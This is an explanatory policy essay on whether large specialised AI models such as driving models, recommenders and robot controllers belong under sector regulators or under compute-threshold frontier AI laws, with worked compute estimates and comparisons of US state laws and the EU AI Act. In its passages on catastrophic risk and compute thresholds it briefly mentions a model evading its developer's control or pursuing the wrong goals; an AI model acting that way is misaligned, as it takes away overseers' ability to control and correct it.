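# Sector regulators or a horizontal frontier AI law for large specialised AI models

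## The models in question and the two ways to regulate them

A large specialised model is an AI model trained with very large amounts of computing power and used for one kind of task, such as driving a car, ranking posts or moving a robot's arms. Suppose a carmaker trains a driving model for three months on 20,000 chips, as many as a company might use for a chatbot. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, has an obvious claim to supervise the model because it will steer cars on public roads. A body that enforces a law on the most powerful AI models might also claim it because its training used so much computing power. Some people would leave supervision to NHTSA and its counterparts in product safety and online platforms. Others argue that these regulators lack machine-learning skill and would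 miss abilities that carry over from one field to another, so a general law should cover these models as well.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a model as a large collection of numbers (its parameters) arranged in a certain structure (its architecture). Training means exposing the model to data and adjusting the parameters along the way. For a driving model, the data might be recordings of human drivers, and each adjustment brings the model's predicted steering a little closer to what the driver did. This process requires arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

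This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would carry out about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

That figure assumes a chip that never waits. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, adds a factor for utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips really achieve. Large training runs typically manage 30–50%. The estimate is then:

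training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

For the carmaker, assume that each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), that utilisation is 35%, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It also falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds that frontier AI laws usually use. The carmaker would have to run the same cluster for about 165 days to reach 10^26.

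Utilisation is the weakest input. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report, applies this formula to the developer's own language models for the EU AI Act. For the larger model, the developer replaced a flat 30% with rates measured at each stage of training a smaller one, which made the total about 2.2 times higher. Both models were still far below any threshold, but for a run like the carmaker's, a factor of two could determine whether the total exceeds 10^26.

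Researchers also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, on the grounds that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total. But Epoch AI points out that newer methods, such as training a model to reason, can use significant compute and often add more capability per operation than other late-stage training.

### Recommenders, driving models and robot controllers

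A recommender predicts how a person will respond to a post, video or advertisement, and the platform uses the predictions to decide what to show. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system, which first condenses a member's history of searches, views and clicks into a compact memory. It then compares each candidate item with that memory to estimate the chance of a response such as a click. A separate policy picks the items the member sees. The system handles about 20,000 requests a second, each with roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates, which works out at 10 to 24 million predictions a second.

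For years, most recommenders improved little when developers gave them more compute. At Meta, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) built recommenders that treat a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and described them in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Quality kept rising with training compute across three orders of magnitude, up to the scale of GPT-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Some developers now start from a pretrained language model instead, as in *PLUM* (2025).

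The best current figures are for GEM, the model behind advertising on Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2025) calls it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation, and uses it mainly to teach hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. According to Meta (2026), GEM trains on several thousand latest-generation chips at 20–25% utilisation, and its training compute quadrupled in twelve months. It has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. The sparse parameters sit in lookup tables that hold a short list of numbers for each value of a feature, such as a user or an item. Each prediction reads only a few rows, and Epoch AI counts such a lookup as zero operations. A recommender with a trillion parameters may therefore need far less compute than a chatbot with the same number, so the parameter count in the title of *Massive Memorization with Hundreds of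 Trillions of Parameters*, a recommender paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, is a poor guide to training compute.

Meta gives no total for GEM, but the formula allows a rough guess. A 90-day run on 5,000 chips, each capable of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second (the figure in *Thomson* for Nvidia's B200), would use about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 22% utilisation. The number of chips, their type and the length of the run are assumptions. If Meta measures utilisation against the chips' faster low-precision modes, the total could be about twice as high. The length of the run is the most awkward assumption because Meta keeps refreshing GEM with new data and training has no natural end. A full year at the same rate would use about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Zhai and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own models and reported compute per year.

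Driving models turn images from cameras, and often signals from radar or laser sensors, into a path for the car or into steering and braking commands. The model has to run many times a second on the car's own computer, so it is small compared with the models behind chatbots. Small models can still take a lot of training. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for transformers, the design behind most language models, is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of data, that the model processes. A driving model with 10 billion parameters would therefore need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is a huge amount of driving video, though a large fleet of cars records video all day. A developer can also train a much bigger model that stays in the data centre and use it to simulate traffic or to teach the model in the car.

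Published compute figures for driving models are scarce. A carmaker's announcement of a large cluster does not show how much compute went into any one model, since developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of the research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

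Robot controllers turn camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", into movements of joints and grippers. Epoch AI estimated training compute for 26 models that handle real objects, with data up to August 2025, and found that the largest typically used about 1% as much as the frontier models of the day. The highest estimate, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, was for two 2022 Google systems that contained the language model PaLM. Epoch AI counts the full training history of any component that affects the robot's actions. On that basis, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but only about 10^23 of that was for robot-specific training, the most among the ten models Epoch AI checked.

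Robot controllers may have grown substantially since then. Epoch AI's compute trend line for the leading ones rose about 4.5-fold a year and, had it continued, would have passed 10^25 by about August 2026. That is probably an overestimate, because the line already ran above every actual model of 2025. Epoch AI thinks scarce robot data and limited hardware hold these models back more than a shortage of chips, since several of the same labs train far larger models for other purposes. If so, compute could rise quickly once data became plentiful. As of August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) still described robotics labs as mostly scaling their own models on their own data, with small vision-language models to parse commands and images.

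### How many exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

No recommender, driving model or robot controller appears to have been documented above either level. Epoch AI listed 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and all of them work with language, video or several media at once. The closest to specialised models are the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and Epoch AI marks its judgement on those as speculative. Even counting general-purpose models (models that can competently do many distinct tasks), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10^26 FLOP at only two in April 2025.

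That zero is fairly strong evidence for robot controllers up to August 2025, because Epoch AI searched for them specifically and also surveyed industry news for larger runs. It still had to leave out models whose compute it could not estimate, including Google's Gemini Robotics. The zero is much weaker evidence for the other two kinds. Epoch AI built its list of 33 from the releases of leading AI labs, language benchmarks, chatbot leaderboards and popular downloads, and the other fields it names are audio, biology and game-playing. This search could easily miss an enormous driving model that a company trained for its own cars and never offered to anyone else. GEM is also missing from the list, although on the assumptions above it may well have passed 10^25 by now.

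So the dispute is mostly about models that companies could soon train. Advertising recommenders are the most likely present case, and only at the lower threshold. Another fourfold increase would take the rough figure for GEM from 1.9 × 10^25 to nearly 8 × 10^25, and a little more growth would take it past 10^26. Training at that scale is also becoming common for general-purpose models. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The carmaker with 20,000 chips is hypothetical, but its cluster would not be unusual.

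### Sector regulators and horizontal frontier laws

A sector regulator is a public body with powers over one field of activity. Examples are NHTSA and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act against platforms. Such bodies have had decades to build up their tools, four of which matter most here. They write or enforce standards, for example on how a vehicle's brakes must perform. In some fields they also approve products before they go on sale. European countries approve a type of car in advance, whereas American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet NHTSA's standards. When a product turns out to be unsafe, the regulator can press for or order a recall, and the manufacturer must then fix the defect. Regulators can also fine companies that break the rules. A platform has nothing to recall in the ordinary sense, so Ofcom relies more on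 required risk assessments, demands for information and fines.

None of this depends on how a company built the product. If a car brakes when it shouldn't, NHTSA can act whether the cause is a worn sensor, a few lines of faulty code or a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train.

A horizontal frontier law instead puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, whatever sector those models are used in, and commonly uses a compute threshold to identify the models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, identifies such rules in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws use newer tools than sector regulators do. One is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Another is model testing, which the EU Act requires along with assessing and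 reducing large-scale risks and securing the model against theft. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Sexton, the two state laws add protection for whistleblowers and require transparency reports that include risk assessments.

Governments do some of this testing without a frontier AI law. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models but has no regulatory powers, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with developers on a voluntary basis.

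For the carmaker, the two approaches would differ largely in when each regulator acted and what it examined. NHTSA would mostly act after the cars were on the road, when crashes or complaints pointed to a defect, and it would examine whether the vehicle was safe to drive. If a frontier law covered the model, the authority enforcing it would act around the time of training and release, and it would examine the model itself, including what it could do outside a car.

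## Which large specialised models frontier AI laws cover

Whether a frontier law would cover the carmaker's driving model depends on how the law defines the models it covers. Nearly every definition so far begins with a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which the law applies or is presumed to apply. Some add a generality test, which requires that the model can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A law with only a compute threshold covers any model trained with enough compute, including one that only ranks advertisements. American officials and legislators wrote three prominent threshold-only definitions between 2023 and 2025, and none is in force today.

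### Definitions based on compute alone

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government when they were developing "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) explains that the order defined this term twice. The main definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, were useful in a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

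The Department of Commerce was supposed to turn this into technical conditions. Until it did, an interim test required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The test had no condition about breadth, so as worded it covered a driving model above 10^26 operations just as it would a chatbot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

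California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, worked in a similar way. Its final version covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An earlier version had no cost floor but also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the performance clause would have brought in small, efficient models as methods improved, while the cost floor would have dropped large models as computing became cheaper. Neither provision depended on how many kinds of task a model could do, although the performance clause referred to benchmarks for foundation models.

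New York added a generality test to its frontier AI law after first defining the models it covered by compute and cost. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models above 10^26 operations with a compute cost over $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it would put broad obligations on "large-scale models without adequate specificity". She and the legislature then agreed on amendments, including the generality test, to align the act with California's newer law, and she signed them in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection may not have been about driving models or recommenders.

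### Definitions with a generality test

The newer California law is SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model has to meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set;
- its developer designed it for generality of output;
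- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

The act does not cover a model that fails any one of these criteria, however much compute it took to train. It does not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive", so a developer with an unusual model has to judge for itself whether the model is covered.

New York's amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), are the same in every respect that matters here, but are not yet in force. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Illinois act also applies to foundation models above 10^26. The version that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage has the same three conditions. New York has already opened registration for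 large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

These state laws put most of their duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that can run 20,000 chips for three months will often have that much revenue. So if the driving model counted as a frontier model, the carmaker would probably face the full set of duties: publishing a safety framework, providing summaries of its risk assessments, and reporting regularly to the state on risks from using the model internally.

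Those assessments would concern "catastrophic risk", which the laws define narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A faulty software update that made hundreds of cars brake on a motorway might kill more than 50 people, but it would be hard to fit under any of those headings, because it is closer to careless driving than to murder.

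This gives a fairly concrete way to recognise over-inclusion, where a rule covers models that do not pose the risk it was written for. For an ordinary driving model, the carmaker would be writing about biological weapons and cyberattacks, while the most likely harm, a crash, fell outside the definition. Another clause could cause trouble because it requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or injury, without defining the phrase. A cautious lawyer might advise the carmaker to report every injury crash in which the model was driving.

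The European Union's AI Act reaches a similar result using different criteria. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. However, a model that meets these criteria still falls outside the rules if it lacks "significant generality", and a smaller model can be covered if it is versatile enough.

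Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) gives speech transcription and image upscaling models as examples of excluded models, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only turns text into speech. That model generates language in the literal sense and has ten times the indicative compute, but the Commission would still exclude it because it does one kind of job. The EU's generality test can therefore exclude models that exceed the indicative compute, although Technology's Legal Edge notes that the guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined.

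The EU's better-known threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to models already classed as general-purpose. Above it, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and that enforcement has begun. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

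### Three models under each law

Three invented examples are the carmaker's driving model, trained with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a social media company's recommender, trained with 2 × 10^26, and a robot controller. The controller is a language model that an AI lab trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a separate robot maker fine-tuned with a further 10^24 to move a robot's arms. The fine-tuning used about ten times as much compute as the robot-specific training of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5.

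| Definition | Generality test | Driving model | Recommender | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (revoked) | None | Outside: too little compute | Inside | Unclear: depends on whether the language model's compute counts |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | None | Outside: too little compute | Inside, at 2024 prices | Outside in its own right: too little fine-tuning |
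| SB 53 (in force); amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Three conditions | Outside: too little compute and too narrow | Probably outside: too narrow | Outside for a separate robot maker; arguable if the lab does the fine-tuning |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | "Significant generality" | Outside: too narrow | Outside, unless it also generates language and does many tasks | No new model-provider duties for the robot maker; the language model stays inside |

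The driving model is outside every definition, but a longer training run would bring it under the compute-only ones. A 165-day run would reach 10^26 and take about 79 million chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume for an Nvidia H100, the run would cost about $143 million, so the model would also exceed SB 1047's cost floor. Under SB 53 the longer run would make no difference as long as the model only drove cars.

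A carmaker could still come close to the EU definition unintentionally if it also trained a large simulator that produced realistic video of traffic from written descriptions. The Commission treats that kind of output as a sign of generality, so the carmaker would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. The same applies to a driving model that explains its decisions in sentences. I expect both would qualify, but the carmaker would need to argue that they do.

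The recommender is the clearest case of over-inclusion. It does one kind of job, but its training run is well above 10^26 operations, so the interim test of Executive Order 14110 would have covered it, as would SB 1047, at least at first. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, put the compute cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which makes this one $140 million, or nearer $290 million at the carmaker's lower utilisation of 35%. Both figures are above SB 1047's $100 million floor. But Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the lower figure would fall below the floor in about a year and the higher one in a little over three. Falling compute prices would therefore eventually have removed the recommender from SB 1047, regardless of what it does, along with equally large chatbots.

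The recommender uses enough compute to meet SB 53's threshold, and its data set is arguably broad, since it might include billions of people's responses to every sort of post. But it doesn't meet the requirement for generality of output, because it only estimates how likely someone is to click, watch or buy. Meta's use of the term "foundation model" for GEM doesn't settle the legal question. A recommender built from a pretrained language model, as in *PLUM*, is harder to classify. If it can still write text and answer questions, a regulator could reasonably question whether it has stopped being general.

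Even then, SB 53 might not require a transparency report. Developers owe one when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A platform that runs a recommender on its own servers may never do that. The EU rules are broader here, because the European Commission treats a general-purpose model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others.

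For the robot controller, the result depends on who did the fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The robot maker has used only 10^24, so it is not a frontier developer. If the lab did the fine-tuning instead, the total would be 3.01 × 10^26 and the lab would be a frontier developer. It would then owe a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of its model if the controller were still designed for generality of output. A controller that can also hold a conversation may well be, but one that only outputs joint movements is not.

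Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the robot maker, that limit is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times what it used. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields explains, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. That lower limit is still above the robot maker's total, but close to it. Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. Heim and Koessler mention one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

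A frontier law is over-inclusive if it has a compute threshold but no generality test. Such a definition covers the recommender now and would cover the driving model after a longer training run, but these definitions no longer bind anyone. Coverage is still uncertain mainly for specialised models that are derived from language models and keep some of their abilities. Current laws leave out most large specialised models, so people who want a frontier law to cover them complain that the laws are too narrow. Whether a model is "designed for generality" depends on what the developer set out to build, but a model built for one job might turn out to be useful, or dangerous, in another.

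From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This annual review does not include the definition of "foundation model", which contains the generality test. The department could recommend a different compute level fairly easily, but covering the recommender would mean rethinking what the law is about.

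### Compute as a first filter

All of these definitions use a training compute threshold to identify the models that matter. Whether that is sensible depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for general-purpose models, mainly because it roughly tracks risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Compute is also practical to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to tighten security, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model or its data. Developers can't easily game the measure, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Training costs also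 rise with compute, so small companies mostly stay out of scope.

In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results, rather than compute, determine what safety measures a developer must take. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a contaminant above a certain concentration leads to closer study rather than immediate clean-up. Because compute is a crude measure, the duties that depend on it should be light. By this standard SB 53 uses a threshold reasonably, since it mostly requires developers to publish and report. The EU goes further by requiring them to reduce risks and secure their models, but it also lets a provider argue that its model should be exempt.

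Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and techniques applied after training can add capability that training compute doesn't measure, so a threshold fixed in law would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept much of this and cite her when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds. Errors in a first filter are acceptable if the next stage corrects them, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

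For chatbots and similar models, that reply seems mostly right. If a large language model turns out to be harmless, examining it will have wasted only a modest amount of effort. Hooker's point about small models is harder to answer, because a filter cannot correct for dangerous models it never catches, and Heim and Koessler largely leave those models to other rules.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that legal definitions that stack proxies in this way tend to drift from their purpose. Zhai and colleagues found that a recommender gets better at predicting clicks with more compute, but this doesn't bring it closer to designing a pathogen, which is the kind of capability the law is about. The institute also lists much the same practical advantages of compute thresholds as Heim and Koessler do, above all that developers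 can tell in advance whether a rule will apply to them. Adding a generality test ties the threshold more closely to risk and keeps these advantages, but makes the definition somewhat vaguer.

### Thresholds for a single domain

A law could instead give each kind of specialised model its own threshold. Executive Order 14110 did this for biology, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Heim and Koessler set two conditions for such thresholds. Training compute must be strongly related to risk in that domain, and the threshold must not cover so many developers that oversight becomes impractical.

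Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold suits biological models. Tools for a particular biological task, such as predicting protein structure, typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many groups can afford to train them. Data quality also matters more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and there is little research on how they improve with compute. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, though evidence on those is also scarce.

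They do not apply their conditions to driving, recommendation or robotics, but the conditions are worth trying there. The problem is the relationship between training compute and risk. The number of developers would not be an obstacle, since few companies can train a specialised model at 10^25 FLOP.

For driving models, more training may even reduce risk, because the main danger is that the car makes a mistake, and a model with more training should make fewer. Heim and Koessler acknowledge in a footnote that greater accuracy and robustness reduce the risk of failure even as other risks grow, and that nobody has the data to show which effect is larger for general-purpose models. For a model that only drives, the reduction in failures probably matters more. A threshold would then single out the carmakers that had trained their models most thoroughly. A better model will also drive more cars,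 so a rare fault will affect more people, but regulators can measure that directly by counting the cars on the road.

More compute makes a recommender better at holding people's attention, which is close to what critics of social media fear. But the harm also depends heavily on how many people use the platform, how old they are and what the company tells the system to maximise. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to find the most widely used models. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses user numbers alone, requiring risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A regulator worried about recommenders would learn more from user numbers than from compute.

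A robot's strength and speed matter at least as much as the size of its model. A small controller in a heavy industrial arm can injure someone more easily than a huge one in a toy. There is currently no convincing case for a separate compute threshold in any of the three fields, but the evidence on driving and robotics is so sparse that this could change.

### How many models will cross a fixed line

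Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). They expect the number added each year to keep growing. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

These forecasts cover foundation models and notable models in general, so they do not show how many driving models or recommenders will exceed the threshold. But falling prices will affect developers of those models too. If the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations halves every 2.1 years from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, it will be about $10 million by 2030. Many carmakers, retailers and advertising companies could afford that, and under a compute-only law, each of them could become a frontier developer. Under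 SB 53, more cases would depend on the three generality conditions, which hardly anyone has had reason to test so far.

The usual answer is to raise the threshold. The European Commission must adjust the EU figure when technology requires it, and under New York's amended RAISE Act, a state office can recommend changes in an annual report starting in 2028. Yet Heim and Koessler also give reasons to lower thresholds over time, because better methods allow a dangerous model to be built with less compute. Regulators have no formula for weighing the reasons to raise a threshold against the reasons to lower it.

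A relative threshold avoids part of the difficulty. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would exclude most specialised models as long as chatbots were trained with much more compute. However, a company planning a six-month training run would not know whether its model would be covered at the end, since a rival might raise the threshold by completing a larger run in the meantime.

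### Capability-based definitions

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has called for definitions based on what models can do instead of how much compute went into them. This has clear appeal for specialised models, because a law meant to prevent help with biological weapons could cover only the models that provide such help. It would apply to a dangerous model even if it were small, and would exclude a recommender system of any size.

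The main definition in Executive Order 14110 came close to defining covered models by their capabilities. Applying it takes considerable judgement about what counts as a high level of performance at a risky task and when a model could be "easily" modified to reach it. Heim and Koessler's main objection is that a developer can only measure capabilities once there is a model to test, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training. They would first use compute to select models, then test the capabilities of those models.

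California's instructions for updating SB 53 also support defining covered models by compute rather than capability. The Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three criteria, while capability does poorly on at least the first.

Specialised models are also harder to test. An evaluator can ask a chatbot about pathogens and grade the answer, but can't question a driving model, which takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car. To find out whether it had abilities beyond driving, the evaluator would have to fine-tune it for another task and see how quickly it learned. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning as part of any thorough evaluation. But this means a capability-based law takes the most work to apply to the models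 least likely to meet its definition. A generality test is a rougher version of the same idea that takes less work.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of searching for a better definition of a model. A feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, would trigger the rules. Much of what regulators care about concerns the company as a whole, including how it protects its secrets, how it uses unreleased models, and how it decides that a system is safe enough. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole as well as its individual loans.

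The state laws already contain some of this. The $500 million revenue test applies to the company and its affiliates together, and the safety framework must describe internal governance and security. But these duties begin only when the company trains a qualifying model, and they cover only its frontier models.

If the carmaker also had a chatbot division that trained a language model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that model would make the company a large frontier developer under SB 53. The company's framework would have to cover the language model but could leave out the driving model. A company-level law could extend the duties to everything the company does with AI. If both divisions used the same cluster, engineers and training code, the regulator could then examine the security of all of it without first deciding which model each part belonged to.

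The proposal could also cover too many companies. If the trigger were, say, $1 billion a year in AI research spending, a company that built only self-driving cars might qualify and face rules designed for chatbot makers. Counting only spending on general-purpose models would exclude that company, but it would reintroduce the generality test and apply it to budgets, which companies can rearrange more easily than training runs. A company could also move its chatbot work into a subsidiary to avoid the trigger, although counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, would prevent most of this.

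It would also treat similar products differently. If two carmakers sold driving models that do the same job, the frontier regulator would supervise only the model from the carmaker that also has a chatbot division. Whether this is unfair depends on how that carmaker built its model. If it trained the model from scratch on road video, having a chatbot division adds little to the model's risk, and the extra supervision would be hard to justify. If it fine-tuned the model from its own language model, the driving model may have inherited abilities that the rival's model lacks, and the regulator would have good reason to ask about them.

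## The case for leaving specialised models to sector regulators

Supporters of sector regulation would have NHTSA supervise the carmaker's driving model whether or not the company also trains chatbots. Their argument has four premises:

1. A specialised model does harm through its use. A driving model can't hit anyone until someone installs it in a car.
2. The sector regulator knows that use. It has years of accident data and a working sense of how much risk the public will accept.
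3. It already has legal powers over the use, such as pressing for a recall or imposing a fine.
4. A second regime would therefore add cost without adding safety.

The last premise needs its own defence, because a capable regulator with strong powers can still miss something that another regulator would notice. Most people who make the argument also apply it to AI in general, including chatbots. The argument could be right about specialised models even if that broader claim is wrong.

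### Harm comes from use

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from March of that year, made this premise official policy. Ministers declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, and proposed to regulate the outcomes that AI was likely to produce in particular applications. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop, they argued, should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields:

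- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

The principles had no legal force at first, although the government expected to give regulators a duty to take them into account. It kept this context-based approach in its 2024 response to the consultation. Under this approach, the compute used to train the carmaker's model matters much less than whether the model drives lorries on motorways or moves pallets around a closed warehouse.

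Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same argument using car parts in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023). He points out that NHTSA set standards for these parts because of what they do in a vehicle, rather than because of anything intrinsic to them. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that a mathematician runs as a hobby needs no regulator.

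Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the premise to advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect both its benefits and its risks to come mainly from deployment. In their phishing example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than limits on the model do. They call regulators' emphasis on use "appropriate", but make exceptions for measures such as transparency requirements.

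The electricity comparison came up again on 4 February 2026, when Andrew Breeze of Ofcom gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. A member had suggested that AI might need its own regulator, as medicines do. According to the uncorrected transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Breeze asked whether AI is a general-purpose technology that governments "delegate to sectors where we think its impacts are particularly acute", or something closer to pharmaceuticals. He left the question open, but said that Ofcom had a good grasp of its own sectors and would want any co-ordinating body to delegate to it where it had the expertise.

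Some harms, however, can occur before anyone uses a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that an insider could sabotage a developer's internal safety systems. With a driving model, most such failures would become dangerous only once the model was used on the road. Theft of the model would mainly harm the carmaker.

The journalist Derek Thompson raises a more serious objection, arguing that AI's risks, unlike those of earlier technologies, are emergent and unknown even to developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. If he is right, a regulator that examines only a model's intended use may miss these risks. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions on developers burden companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and gain only a few months before competitors match the ability. They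 would rather protect the likely targets, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals and grid operators find their security flaws.

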